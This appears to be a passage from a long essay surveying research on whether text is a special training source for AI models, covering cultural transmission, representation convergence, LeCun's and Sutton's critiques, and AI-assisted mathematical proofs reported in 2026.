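Their experiment also shows how much a written record can leave out. They gave 570 students a computer game in which players combined materials to discover tools and used the tools to build totem poles. In some chains, four people played for 25 minutes each, and each newcomer received a list of all the recipes found so far. Other people came back on four separate days and received their own lists. The returning players did much better. By the last session, they needed 3.2 minutes to rebuild what they had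 inherited, while the newcomers needed 8.7 minutes to rebuild less.

Practice explains some of the difference. The lists also left out every failed combination, which the returning players might remember. Derex and colleagues mention theoretical models in which a culture stops advancing because people spend all their time learning what is already known. A language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so this limit should affect it much less. But its training text still omits most of people's failures and nearly all of their practice.

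### Efficient words and learnable languages

The experiments so far treat language as a finished tool. Two lines of research suggest that repeated use has shaped languages so that words convey information efficiently and learners can acquire a language from a small sample of it.

Zaslavsky, Kemp, Regier and Tishby, in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), studied how languages divide up colours. They used a method from information theory called the information bottleneck, according to which an efficient vocabulary is one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

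F = I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

U is the colour, M is the speaker's slightly uncertain perception of it, and W is the word. Mutual information, I, is the number of bits that knowing one thing provides about another. I(M; W) is the complexity of the vocabulary, or how much detail about the speaker's perception the words preserve. I(W; U) is its accuracy, or how much the listener learns about the colour. β sets how much weight accuracy gets relative to complexity.

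Suppose there are only four shades, two reds and two blues, all equally common. Speakers never confuse red with blue, but a quarter of the time they mistake one red for the other, or one blue for the other.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | F when β = 2 | F when β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Red" and "blue" | 1 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| A word for each shade | 2 | 1.19 | −0.38 | −5.13 |

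Separating red from blue takes one bit and gives the listener one bit of information. Naming each shade takes another bit but gives the listener only 0.19 bits more, because the speaker is often wrong about the shade. Two words are best when β is 2, and four become worthwhile only when β exceeds about 5.3.

Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the method to English and to 110 languages from the World Color Survey, most of them spoken in small non-industrial societies. The languages had very different numbers of colour words, but nearly all came close to the best accuracy possible for their complexity. Most were also more efficient than artificial versions in which the researchers had shifted the boundaries between colours. So at least for colour, when a speaker replaces a perception with a word, most of the lost detail would have added a lot of complexity and given the listener little information.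 Colour is a favourable case because scientists can measure how similar two colours look, whereas nobody has a comparable scale for the meanings of "fair" or "cause".

Simon Kirby, a linguist at Edinburgh, studies how languages become learnable. In an experiment with Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith (2008), people learned made-up names for 27 pictures that varied in colour, shape and movement. Each person saw names for only about half the pictures and then had to name them all. The next person learned from those answers, in chains of ten people. Kirby calls this process iterated learning.

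The names began as random strings of syllables, so nobody could guess the name of a picture they had not studied. In the first version of the experiment, the languages became easier to learn by losing words, until one name covered many pictures. In another version, the researchers removed duplicate names before passing the language on, so it had to stay expressive. The names then developed a beginning that showed the colour and an ending that showed the movement, which let learners correctly name pictures they had not studied. Each participant was only trying to reproduce what they had learned, not to design this system.

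Later work by Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith (2015) suggests that both pressures are necessary. When the same two people kept talking to each other and no newcomers had to learn the language, their words stayed distinct but did not become systematic.

Real languages have passed through far longer chains, and every child hears only a small part of what the language can express. Patterns that help a child understand new sentences should therefore survive better than others. The same patterns probably help a neural network predict text, although a network learns differently and might find other patterns easier. Footage of clouds has not been shaped this way, because clouds do not change over generations to become easier to learn.

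### Language models as cultural technologies

If language carries accumulated culture, a program trained on most of the world's public writing might resemble a library more than a mind. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue something similar in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. They argue that a language model does something similar with text, and that thinking of it as an intelligent agent in the making is a mistake. Farrell and Shalizi extended the argument in 2026.

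This account matches Levine's on where a model's abilities come from, and in Taniguchi's formal model, language is also a society's shared summary of its experience. There is some evidence that models inherit people's habits of selection along with the content. When a story is retold from person to person, negative information, social information and details that fit stereotypes survive better than other information. Derex and colleagues report that language models show many of the same tendencies when they summarise the same material.

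Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, expects cultural technologies to be good at passing on what people already know and poor at discovering anything new. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik tested this in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023) by asking how to do a job without the usual tool. Someone who has to draw a circle without a compass might be offered a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate a ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace.

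Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time, and adults about 96%. Among the language models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did so about 9% of the time, Anthropic's Claude about 58% and GPT-4 about 76%. The models came much closer to people when asked only which objects belonged together.

All of these models date from 2022 and 2023, and the paper's subtitle describes what models cannot do "(yet)". OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after text-davinci-003, and the score rose from about 9% to 76%, so the test did not reveal a fixed limit. AI systems have since proved mathematical results that no person had proved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can only pass on what people already know.

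The thesis is compatible with this if it concerns only where models start. People use libraries to make discoveries, and current models are trained further by trial and reward after they have learned from text. But on that reading, calling a model a cultural technology explains its breadth of knowledge without implying a limit on what it can do. The comparison with a library also becomes less informative, because a library cannot try an idea, see that it has failed and try another.

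### Language for communication rather than thought

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson raise a different difficulty in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), which is that language seems neither necessary nor sufficient for thought. Some people with severe aphasia have lost almost all ability to use or understand language after brain damage, yet may still be able to do arithmetic, solve logic problems, play chess and work out what somebody else believes. In brain scans of healthy people, the regions that process language respond little during many such tasks. Other people have fluent language but serious difficulty reasoning.

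Fedorenko and colleagues add that languages look like systems for communicating efficiently. Common words tend to be short, for instance, and speakers tend to put closely related words near each other. The research on colour names also supports this view.

If Fedorenko and colleagues are right, a model that has learned to produce fluent language has not necessarily learned to think. But text could still store the results of thinking, even if the thinking did not use language. A mathematician could find a proof without using words and then write it down, and a reader would still get the proof. Fedorenko and colleagues also call language a powerful tool for transmitting cultural knowledge, which is the role this view gives to text.

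Their argument is a stronger objection to the idea that text also records how people think. If much reasoning happens outside language, people's writing is a report prepared for others and may leave out steps they never put into words. This would fit Levine's suggestion that language models have the products of human learning but not the process.

The evidence from aphasia is limited here because most of these patients lost their language as adults. By then they had spent decades learning arithmetic and chess, partly from what other people told them. Their abilities show that someone can use such knowledge without language, but not how much of it they could have acquired that way. The separation between language and these abilities is also a finding about human brains. A network that has to predict the next line of a proof may develop its own machinery for mathematics, because grammar alone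 doesn't determine which line comes next.

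## The view that text is one kind of data among many

A network trained to predict the next frame of a video may also develop its own machinery for modeling what the video shows. If so, the source of the data matters less than having enough of it in a form a network can use. On this view, networks were trained on text first because it was compact, plentiful and convenient.

Neuroscience gives this view some support. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a form of predictive coding, the theory of the brain that Taniguchi extended to societies. Under this theory, the brain predicts sights and sounds, and doesn't need text to begin.

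### One form of law for many kinds of data

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained networks of one design, the transformer, on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems, and compared them with existing results for text. In every case, the loss followed a scaling law of the usual form, written here for one quantity at a time:

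L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is either model size or the computing power used for training. L∞, x₀ and α are fitted constants, and L∞ corresponds to the earlier E. For video, α was 0.24 when x was model size, so making the model ten times larger divided the removable error by about 1.7.

The value of α varied, but the best way to use a computing budget was nearly the same for text, pictures, video and mathematics. With ten times the computing power, the best model was about five times larger. Tong and colleagues' later estimates differ for vision and language, which weakens this part of the result.

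A shared curve does not show that the models learn equally useful things. A model of the view from a window, for example, can move down the curve by getting better at predicting clouds. The formula has three adjustable constants, so it can fit many kinds of steady improvement. It also fitted the mathematics problems, which a program had generated, so a good fit does not show whether the data contains human thinking.

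The image models learned something useful about images. When Henighan and colleagues retrained them to classify small photographs, larger models made fewer errors, even at sizes where pixel prediction had almost stopped improving. Models learned much less about language from pictures. In models trained on pictures with captions, including a picture of 32 × 32 pixels reduced the total error on its caption by about 8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The average error per word was about 3.4 nats, so the picture provided about as much information as two or three words of the caption. The pictures were tiny, though, and many of the captions had little to do with them.

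### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) makes the bolder claim that networks trained on different kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and similar inputs get similar lists. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, says in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* that vision and language models align because "they're both shadows of the same world".

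The paper argues that few representations can serve many tasks at once, so models that do more have fewer to choose from. Larger models are also more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. For an idealised world, the paper gives a mathematical argument based on pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would produce:

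PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

If cups and saucers each appear in one scene in 100, and both appear in one scene in 200, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 50, or about 3.9. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occurred close together from those that did not. Under certain conditions, the similarity such a network assigns to two things equals their PMI plus a constant. If every event had exactly one picture and one sentence, cups and saucers would occur together as often in the pictures as in the sentences, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities.

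Real data don't meet that condition, since the sentence "The glass fell off the table and broke" fits many different videos. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that two models may align only to the extent that their data share information.

To measure alignment, they took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item i, they listed the ten pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, V(i), and the ten captions that the language model represented most similarly, T(i). The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists:

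alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ |V(i) ∩ T(i)| / k, with n = 1,024 and k = 10

If the lists for a lighthouse share two items, the lighthouse scores 0.2. Unrelated models would average about 0.01. The best pair reached 0.16, and language models that predicted text better tended to score higher. The paper leaves open whether 0.16, out of a maximum of 1, is a strong or weak result.

Part of the shortfall comes from sparse test data. *Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared 121 vision and language models using short videos. With several frames and up to ten captions for each video, some scores came close to 0.4 without retraining. A single caption probably describes too little of a scene to place it among its neighbours.

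*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the way of measuring had inflated the similarity scores of large models. On some measures, longer lists of numbers look more alike even when they are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers of the networks, and deep networks have more layers to compare, so a lucky match is more likely. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, repeated the procedure, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data produced. With this correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall layout, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours.

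You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object to how earlier work concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods. Its comparison changes two things at once, they argue, because the neighbour score ignores exact distances while the measures of overall layout depend on them. They joined all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models shared. This large-scale structure also converged as models grew. Agreement weakened, both locally and globally, when they required the distances to match as well.

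The most damaging result comes from *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the test with up to 15 million candidates for the ten nearest neighbours. The score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models trained on the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. A picture of a car may have only a few other vehicles to match among 1,024 items, but among millions, the vision model finds cars photographed from the same angle while the language model finds captions about the same make. Agreement held steady only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of all items.

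More detailed captions helped up to a length of 100 to 250 words but still left a large gap. When Koepke and colleagues ranked newer language models by reasoning tests, the upward trend did not continue, although it partly continued on tests closer to next-word prediction. So vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the contents of each differently.

There is also a philosophical objection that measured similarity between two models does not establish what either represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but argues that the idea of converging on reality itself is unclear, because reality is not a representation.

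Even full alignment between vision and language models would not settle whether text is special. If captions record what people saw, a model trained on captions should sort the world much as a vision model does. Aligned models can also differ in ability, since a vision model can group pictures as a language model groups captions without being able to write a program. Huh and colleagues themselves say that scale may be sufficient without being equally efficient for every method, so someone could accept their hypothesis and still think that text is by far the most efficient way to reach the shared representation.

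### Effort, tests and tools

If text has no special status, it may lead simply because developers have worked harder on it. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* that the internet has plenty of both text and video but that researchers have explored video models less. The 2020 scaling experiments, for example, used about 100 hours of video, while Yang and colleagues say YouTube alone has more than ten thousand years of footage, about a million times as much. The language models in the experiments' comparison were also much larger than any of the video models.

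But Yang and colleagues do not measure spending, and methods that get results tend to attract money. Neglect also can't be the whole explanation if the hope of getting intelligence from video came first. Huh and colleagues mention a subtler version, the "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds partly because it suits the available chips.

Tests may also favour text. Anyone can ask a language model a question, but evaluating a video model usually requires expensive extra training for each task, as Zhu and colleagues note. Comparisons between vision models can also mislead. Models trained on images alone had done worse at answering questions about pictures than models trained on images with captions, and many researchers credited the captions. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), from Meta, trained both kinds on the same images. The image-only models improved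 faster as model size and data increased, and at up to seven billion parameters they matched the caption-trained models on a wide range of tests.

This is good evidence that a vision model can learn things without captions that people thought required them. It is weaker evidence about general ability, because the tests were about pictures and the images came from a collection whose creators had used captions to decide what to include.

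Good tools for pictures and video also came later than those for text. In the 2020 experiments, a 32 × 32 picture took 3,072 tokens when every colour value was a token, while a learned code fitted a picture with four times as many pixels into 256 tokens. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, published in 2024, four years after GPT-3, was partly inspired by the scaling of language models and proposed predicting a picture from coarse to fine instead of in a row of patches. Yang and colleagues add that language models had settled on one architecture while video researchers were still choosing among three, each with serious drawbacks. One predicts tokens in order and is slow, another removes noise from whole frames and struggles with long videos, and a third fills in masked pieces and makes errors by treating them as independent.

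This explanation is more convincing than the one from effort, but text was easy to divide into tokens because writers had already put their material into words. The lead in tools may therefore result partly from the processing that this view considers unimportant, although the discrete form of text might matter even without the thought behind it.

### Video as a common interface

Yang and colleagues think that language models succeeded because text both stores knowledge and can express almost any task. They argue that video can do the same for the physical world. To estimate depth, for example, a user can show a video model several photographs, each followed by an image of how far away everything is, and then a new photograph. The model should generate the new photograph's depth image as the next frame. For a robot, the model can generate a video of an arm doing the task, and a second program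 can work out the motor commands. One model trained on recordings of the game Minecraft predicts both the next screen and the player's next action.

These examples make it plausible that predicting frames could unite many visual tasks, as predicting words did for language. Later work with Google's Veo model also supports this idea. But many of the uses Yang and colleagues describe still begin with a written instruction that states the task. When they asked for videos explaining how to do something, the results were too generic to answer the question fully.

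Objects also sometimes vanish from generated videos, perhaps because small objects, like the pedestrians in Levine's example of the camera at the window, contribute little to the loss. The available video is also biased, because people post what other people want to watch. An engineer might want hours of footage of flowing water, but hardly anyone uploads it.

### Language models as restricted world models

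Another way to deny text a special status is to treat language models as a narrow case of world models. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) defines a world model as a set of possible states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. In a language model, the state is the text so far, the only action is to add one token, and the rule appends that token to the text. A more general world model could have a continuous state, such as the position and speed of a falling glass, and actions such as reaching for the glass.

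This is true largely by definition, since the same construction makes any program that writes one symbol after another a world model. The rule for adding a token is trivial, as Dubois acknowledges, and only the choice of token is interesting.

Experiments with the board game Othello give Dubois better evidence. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves, then found that they could read the whole board from its internal activity with more than 99% accuracy. The network must have worked out the board from a record of actions alone. However, Othello has simple rules and a small board, and a list of moves is far tidier than footage.

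Dubois also describes intermediate steps between language models and general world models. A model can learn from internet text to predict several tokens at once, a summary of the text to come, or its own next internal state. Learning to predict the effects of outside actions, as LeCun proposes, requires recordings of what someone did and what happened next. Dubois estimates that about a billion such samples exist, compared with about ten trillion tokens of text. Samples and tokens are not equivalent units, but the gap is still large.

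Dubois concedes that text has a further advantage because researchers developed the transformer for discrete tokens. Vision models handle images by cutting them into patches, but it is unclear whether the same design will work for continuous states. If these two practical advantages account for text's lead, that lead should shrink as people record more actions and design better networks.

### Predictions and early tests

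The main prediction is that training on other modalities will produce general abilities comparable to those learned from text, given suitable representations and enough computing power. This is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that the representations were not yet suitable. The prediction would clearly succeed if a model trained on video without speech, captions or visible writing acquired abilities well beyond vision. Most leading video generators learn from captioned clips, so their successes do not test it.

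It is easier to test whether other data improve language models. Huh and colleagues expect each pixel to be worth some number of words for training a language model. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports training models of up to three billion parameters on the same 250 billion tokens of text, with up to 75 billion tokens of multimodal data added for some of them. Overall performance on text stayed about the same, but the models with multimodal data did better at written puzzles about mazes and maps, and their advantage grew with model size. These models also had more training in total, though that alone should have helped with other written tasks too. So pictures seem to have taught them something about space that they could use in words, but did not make them better at language in general.

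Evidence that language models help vision models is less informative than evidence of the reverse, because both views predict it. *TextTeacher* (2026) found that guidance from a language model during training made vision models more accurate, and that it worked better than guidance from another vision model. The second result is some evidence against the view that text is just one more source of data.

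Huh and colleagues' hypothesis also implies that larger models should transfer more of what they learn between modalities. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested this by training models on facts in either images or text, then testing them on those facts in the other form. Some knowledge transferred, but a significant gap remained. Larger models memorized more overall, but the transfer rate stayed nearly the same.

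## The view that text leaves out too much and learning must start from experience

Some researchers think that adding pictures to a language model will not fix its flaws. They agree with Levine that people selected and abstracted the world before writing about it, but they see this as the problem, because a model that receives finished abstractions may never learn to form its own. LeCun wants machines to learn by watching the physical world and acting in it. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), cares mainly that a machine tries things and finds out what happens, which it can also do inside a computer.

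### LeCun's case against text

LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss why prediction worked so much better for text than for video. LeCun had spent at least ten years on video, hoping that a system trained to predict what happens next would learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. He was surprised by how well such a simple method worked for text, and he attributes this to the finite number of words. A language model can give every token a probability, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame. At 224 × 224 pixels and three bytes per pixel, the number of possible frames has more than 362,000 digits.

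Much of what happens in a video is also unpredictable. In *AI for the Real World*, LeCun gave Gamble the example of a pen balanced on someone's hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall, but not which way. He wants machines to predict the fall and ignore the direction. His joint-embedding models are designed to do this by predicting an abstract summary of a scene instead of its pixels. He compares such a summary to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume and temperature without using the positions of individual molecules.

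LeCun therefore agrees with Levine that abstraction makes prediction useful. They differ over whether a machine can take its abstractions from people. Engineers use the gas law without having discovered it, so borrowing an abstraction works when somebody has already found a good description. It helps less with a particular chemical plant or a patient's blood sugar, the sorts of systems LeCun wants his company, AMI Labs, to model.

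He also complains that language models cannot foresee what their actions will do. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called them "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that, at a conference in Paris, he pointed to the lack of cars that can drive themselves everywhere, domestic robots, and machines that can do what a house cat does. This gap is real, but it doesn't show that text is the cause. Levine, for example, can explain it by the scarcity of robot data.

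LeCun told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of actions, which is too strong. A language model can predict what will happen to a glass pushed off a table. Sutton makes a more careful claim in *Richard Sutton*, where he tells Patel that language models predict what a person would say and are "mimicking things that have a model of the world: people". Patel objected that a model will predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that a different reply would not surprise the model, because the model would not change as a result. The model's parameters do stay fixed once training ends, but the model can still change course within a conversation.

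### A four-year-old's eyes

LeCun's best-known argument compares a child with a training set. In the version he gave Gamble, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes = 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

He compares this with about 10^14 bytes of text, which he says would take someone 400,000 years to read. So the child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from its training text.

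The figures for the child are reasonable. Over four years, 16,000 hours comes to about 11 hours a day. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea pigs' retinas, that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or 1.25 bytes a second per fibre. However, the sum counts the two eyes as separate sources, though they see nearly the same scene.

At four bytes per token, 10^14 bytes is 25 trillion tokens, a plausible size for a large training set. LeCun's reading time is about right too, since someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 460,000 years to read that much. But Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, or about 2 × 10^15 bytes. That is far more than the child has seen, and about 20 times the figure that The Next Web describes as all the text on the internet.

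Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an earlier version of LeCun's comparison, which assumed ten bytes a second per optic nerve fibre and only 10^13 tokens of text at two bytes each. On those figures, LeCun calculated that a child takes in 50 times as much data as the text contains.

| Comparison | Through the eyes, in bytes | Text, in bytes | Eyes to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version recorded by Le | 1.15 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^13 | about 58 to 1 |
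| 2026 version | 1.15 × 10^14 | 10^14 | about 1 to 1 |
| 2026 version, against the indexed web | 1.15 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 | about 1 to 18 |

The ratio changes by a factor of about a thousand between the first and last rows, so the argument can't depend on its exact value.

A more basic objection is that bytes do not measure how much there is to learn. A baby who stares at the ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes by LeCun's count, but a second hour would teach the baby almost nothing new. LeCun replies, according to Le's notes, that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, which is true but does not make every redundant byte useful.

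People retain a tiny fraction of what their senses take in. Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* describes Thomas Landauer's review of memory experiments, which found that people remembered about two bits a second whether the material was visual, verbal or musical. At that rate, a four-year-old would have kept about 14 million bytes, or one in every eight million that came through the optic nerves. Memory tests miss much of what a child learns from seeing, such as how to judge distance, so the child probably kept a good deal more.

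LeCun's former laboratory at Meta has also run something like the experiment. According to the summary reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, its V-JEPA 2 model trained on more than a million hours of internet video, about 60 times as many hours as the four-year-old has been awake. With under 62 hours of robot video added, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects, which is impressive but far from what a four-year-old can do. Either children have a better way of learning, or they benefit from acting on what they see, or both.

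People who have been blind from birth receive none of LeCun's 10^14 bytes of visual data, yet they learn to speak and reason normally. Hearing doesn't make up the difference, because each auditory nerve has roughly 30,000 fibres, and at one byte a second per fibre the two ears would supply about 3% of what the eyes do. Ordinary reasoning therefore can't require a huge quantity of visual data. LeCun could answer that a blind child still handles objects, moves around and bumps into things. That argument is better, but it is about learning by acting and no longer depends on counting bytes.

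### The octopus and the fridge

Other critics argue that no amount of text contains meaning. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known version of this argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. A model trained only on text is given the expressions but not the intentions, so they conclude that it cannot learn the relation.

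They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who talk through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting how one speaker will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other speaker sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can get by with vague praise. Then the speaker reports being chased by a bear, with only sticks to hand, and asks what to do. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

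Bender and Koller also tried the bear message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which gave useless replies. GPT-2 could not correctly complete "Three plus five equals" either, and they argued that this was beyond any pure language model. GPT-3, which came out the same year as their paper, learned only from text, yet it got two-digit additions right essentially every time when its prompt included a few worked examples. Today's models also give sensible advice about bears, but they are weaker evidence about what text alone can teach, because many were also trained on images and by trial and reward.

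Correct answers may not amount to understanding, as a defender can say, but the bear example was meant to reveal the difference. If no answer could ever reveal it, the argument implies nothing about what language models can do. The octopus also overheard only two people, while a language model can learn from the web's field guides, hunters' stories and accounts by survivors of bear attacks. And if Andreas is right that text is evidence of what its author intended, a model can at least partly infer the intentions that Bender and Koller say it never sees.

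Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, makes the argument about bodies and the physical world in *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient. His example is the sentence "The fridge is in the apple." It is grammatical, but people reject it because they know how big fridges and apples are. A model that had never perceived anything could reject it too, if it put "the fridge" and "the apple" in separate grammatical classes and learned which class can go inside the other. Given enough text, it could learn such a rule for every combination. Spiegel conjectures that language models work this way, and that their apparent grasp of meaning is an enormous grammar.

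This would be a very wasteful way to predict text, because 10,000 nouns for objects make about 100 million ordered pairs, and each pair would need its own rule. A model that stored something like a size for each noun would need only 10,000 numbers, and it could also judge pairs that nobody had written about. Spiegel himself argues that a model will learn whatever is easiest, and here sizes look easier. It is hard to see why a stored size should count as grammar, even though it is not the experience of failing to get a fridge through a door.

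Spiegel is more convincing on the Othello network that Dubois cites as evidence of a world model. He points out that a list of moves fully determines an Othello board, whereas no description fully determines a physical scene. He adds that people can play Othello with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor that way. The network had also learned some rules that don't hold in every game.

Like Levine, he thinks models train on the end result of human thinking, but he sees this as a weakness because it teaches them to copy people's concepts rather than form new ones.

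### The ceiling argument

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because existing records don't contain theorems and technologies that people don't yet know. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He and Sutton accept that human data gave language models a breadth that earlier systems trained by trial and reward never had.

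Human judgement can impose a similar limit after pretraining. If an expert scores a model's suggestions, the model will not learn strategies that the expert undervalues. A model can also learn the mistakes of the people it is trained on. One trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might explain them by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these explanations by testing their ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards that come from consequences. A health assistant, for example, would learn from a user's resting heart rate rather than a doctor's opinion of its advice.

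Their main example of learning this way is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

Patel suggested to Sutton that such training could start from language models, since they already get some answers right. Sutton disagreed. He said that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers get locked into it and lose to methods that scale better. Go supports his argument. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero, which had never seen a human game, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee, though AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design.

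Nobody has read all human records, so two published results may imply a third that no one has noticed. A model that has learned both could find it without any new data. This would be a counterexample to the simplest form of the ceiling argument, which holds that a learner from human records can't surpass what humans know.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Unlike the Olympiad gold medals that AI systems won in 2025, which were for problems people had already solved, results from 2026 test whether systems that began with human text can go beyond human knowledge. In January, OpenAI and another company, Harmonic, announced a solution to one of Paul Erdős's problems, though TechSpot reports that some mathematicians thought it resembled earlier human work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems then settled Erdős's better-known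 unit distance conjecture in May and the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and that the company released 706 significant results at once in October. It also reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. At least in mathematics, then, these systems have gone beyond what any person knew.

Silver and Sutton could reply that trial and reward took these systems past the ceiling. The details suggest that text and trial both mattered. In August, Anthropic described an attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, which sets a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a particular function, and mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them lie where it predicts. Claude raised this to 67.2% by combining two recent lines of published work with a paper from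 2000. The simple ceiling argument doesn't account for unnoticed implications like this one. But Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. It succeeded after about 60 copies of the model spent a day and a half running thousands of numerical checks and reviewing each other's work.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that a smoothly pushed fluid, starting at rest, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem. OpenAI's staff steered them by moving useful ideas from one group of agents to another. According to Scientific American, the central technique, forcing, came from the human mathematicians Córdoba and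 Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes a closer partnership. The proof builds on Stepanov's argument for a counterpart of the hypothesis in a different number system. One of Stepanov's tools has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge led the work from a simplified problem to a setting where two ideas might combine. Claude then suggested imitating the missing tool with a long chain of known operations. For a sum of length X, the chain has √X operations, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

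Without text, these searches would probably have been hopeless. If a proof takes 50 steps and there are 100 possible moves at each, there are 10^100 routes to try. A model that has learned which moves mathematicians make can ignore nearly all of those routes. LeCun describes successful search as needing one component to propose likely steps and another to evaluate them. Text seems to have supplied most of what the systems use to propose steps, though trial and reward during training also shapes the proposals. Code, calculations and proof-checkers seem to have supplied much of the evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their systems approached the problems but not how much of the systems' skill came from each kind of training.

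The results count against Sutton's opinion that language models are the wrong place to start, though they support his and Silver's belief that going beyond human knowledge takes trial and error. They don't support the idea that the experience must be physical, because these systems needed no camera or body. The results are compatible with LeCun's view. He told Gamble that language models work well for mathematics and coding because most of the reasoning there consists of manipulating symbols. Sutton likewise told Patel that mathematics is more like computation, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". However, his paper with Silver had listed mathematics first among the fields where human data was running out. Williams imagines a model that can solve the hardest problems but struggles to plan a wedding, and leaves open whether the ability will extend much beyond mathematics and code.

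### What its supporters expect

LeCun told Gamble that training on text alone will never reach human-level AI. That is hard to disprove now because few developers still train leading models on text alone. His claim that language models will never manage everyday planning is easier to test. At Brown, he was cautious about his own approach, saying that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path. Spiegel predicted in 2025 that combining text, images and actions in ever larger models would fail "in the near term" to produce human-level physical reasoning and social coordination, without giving a date.

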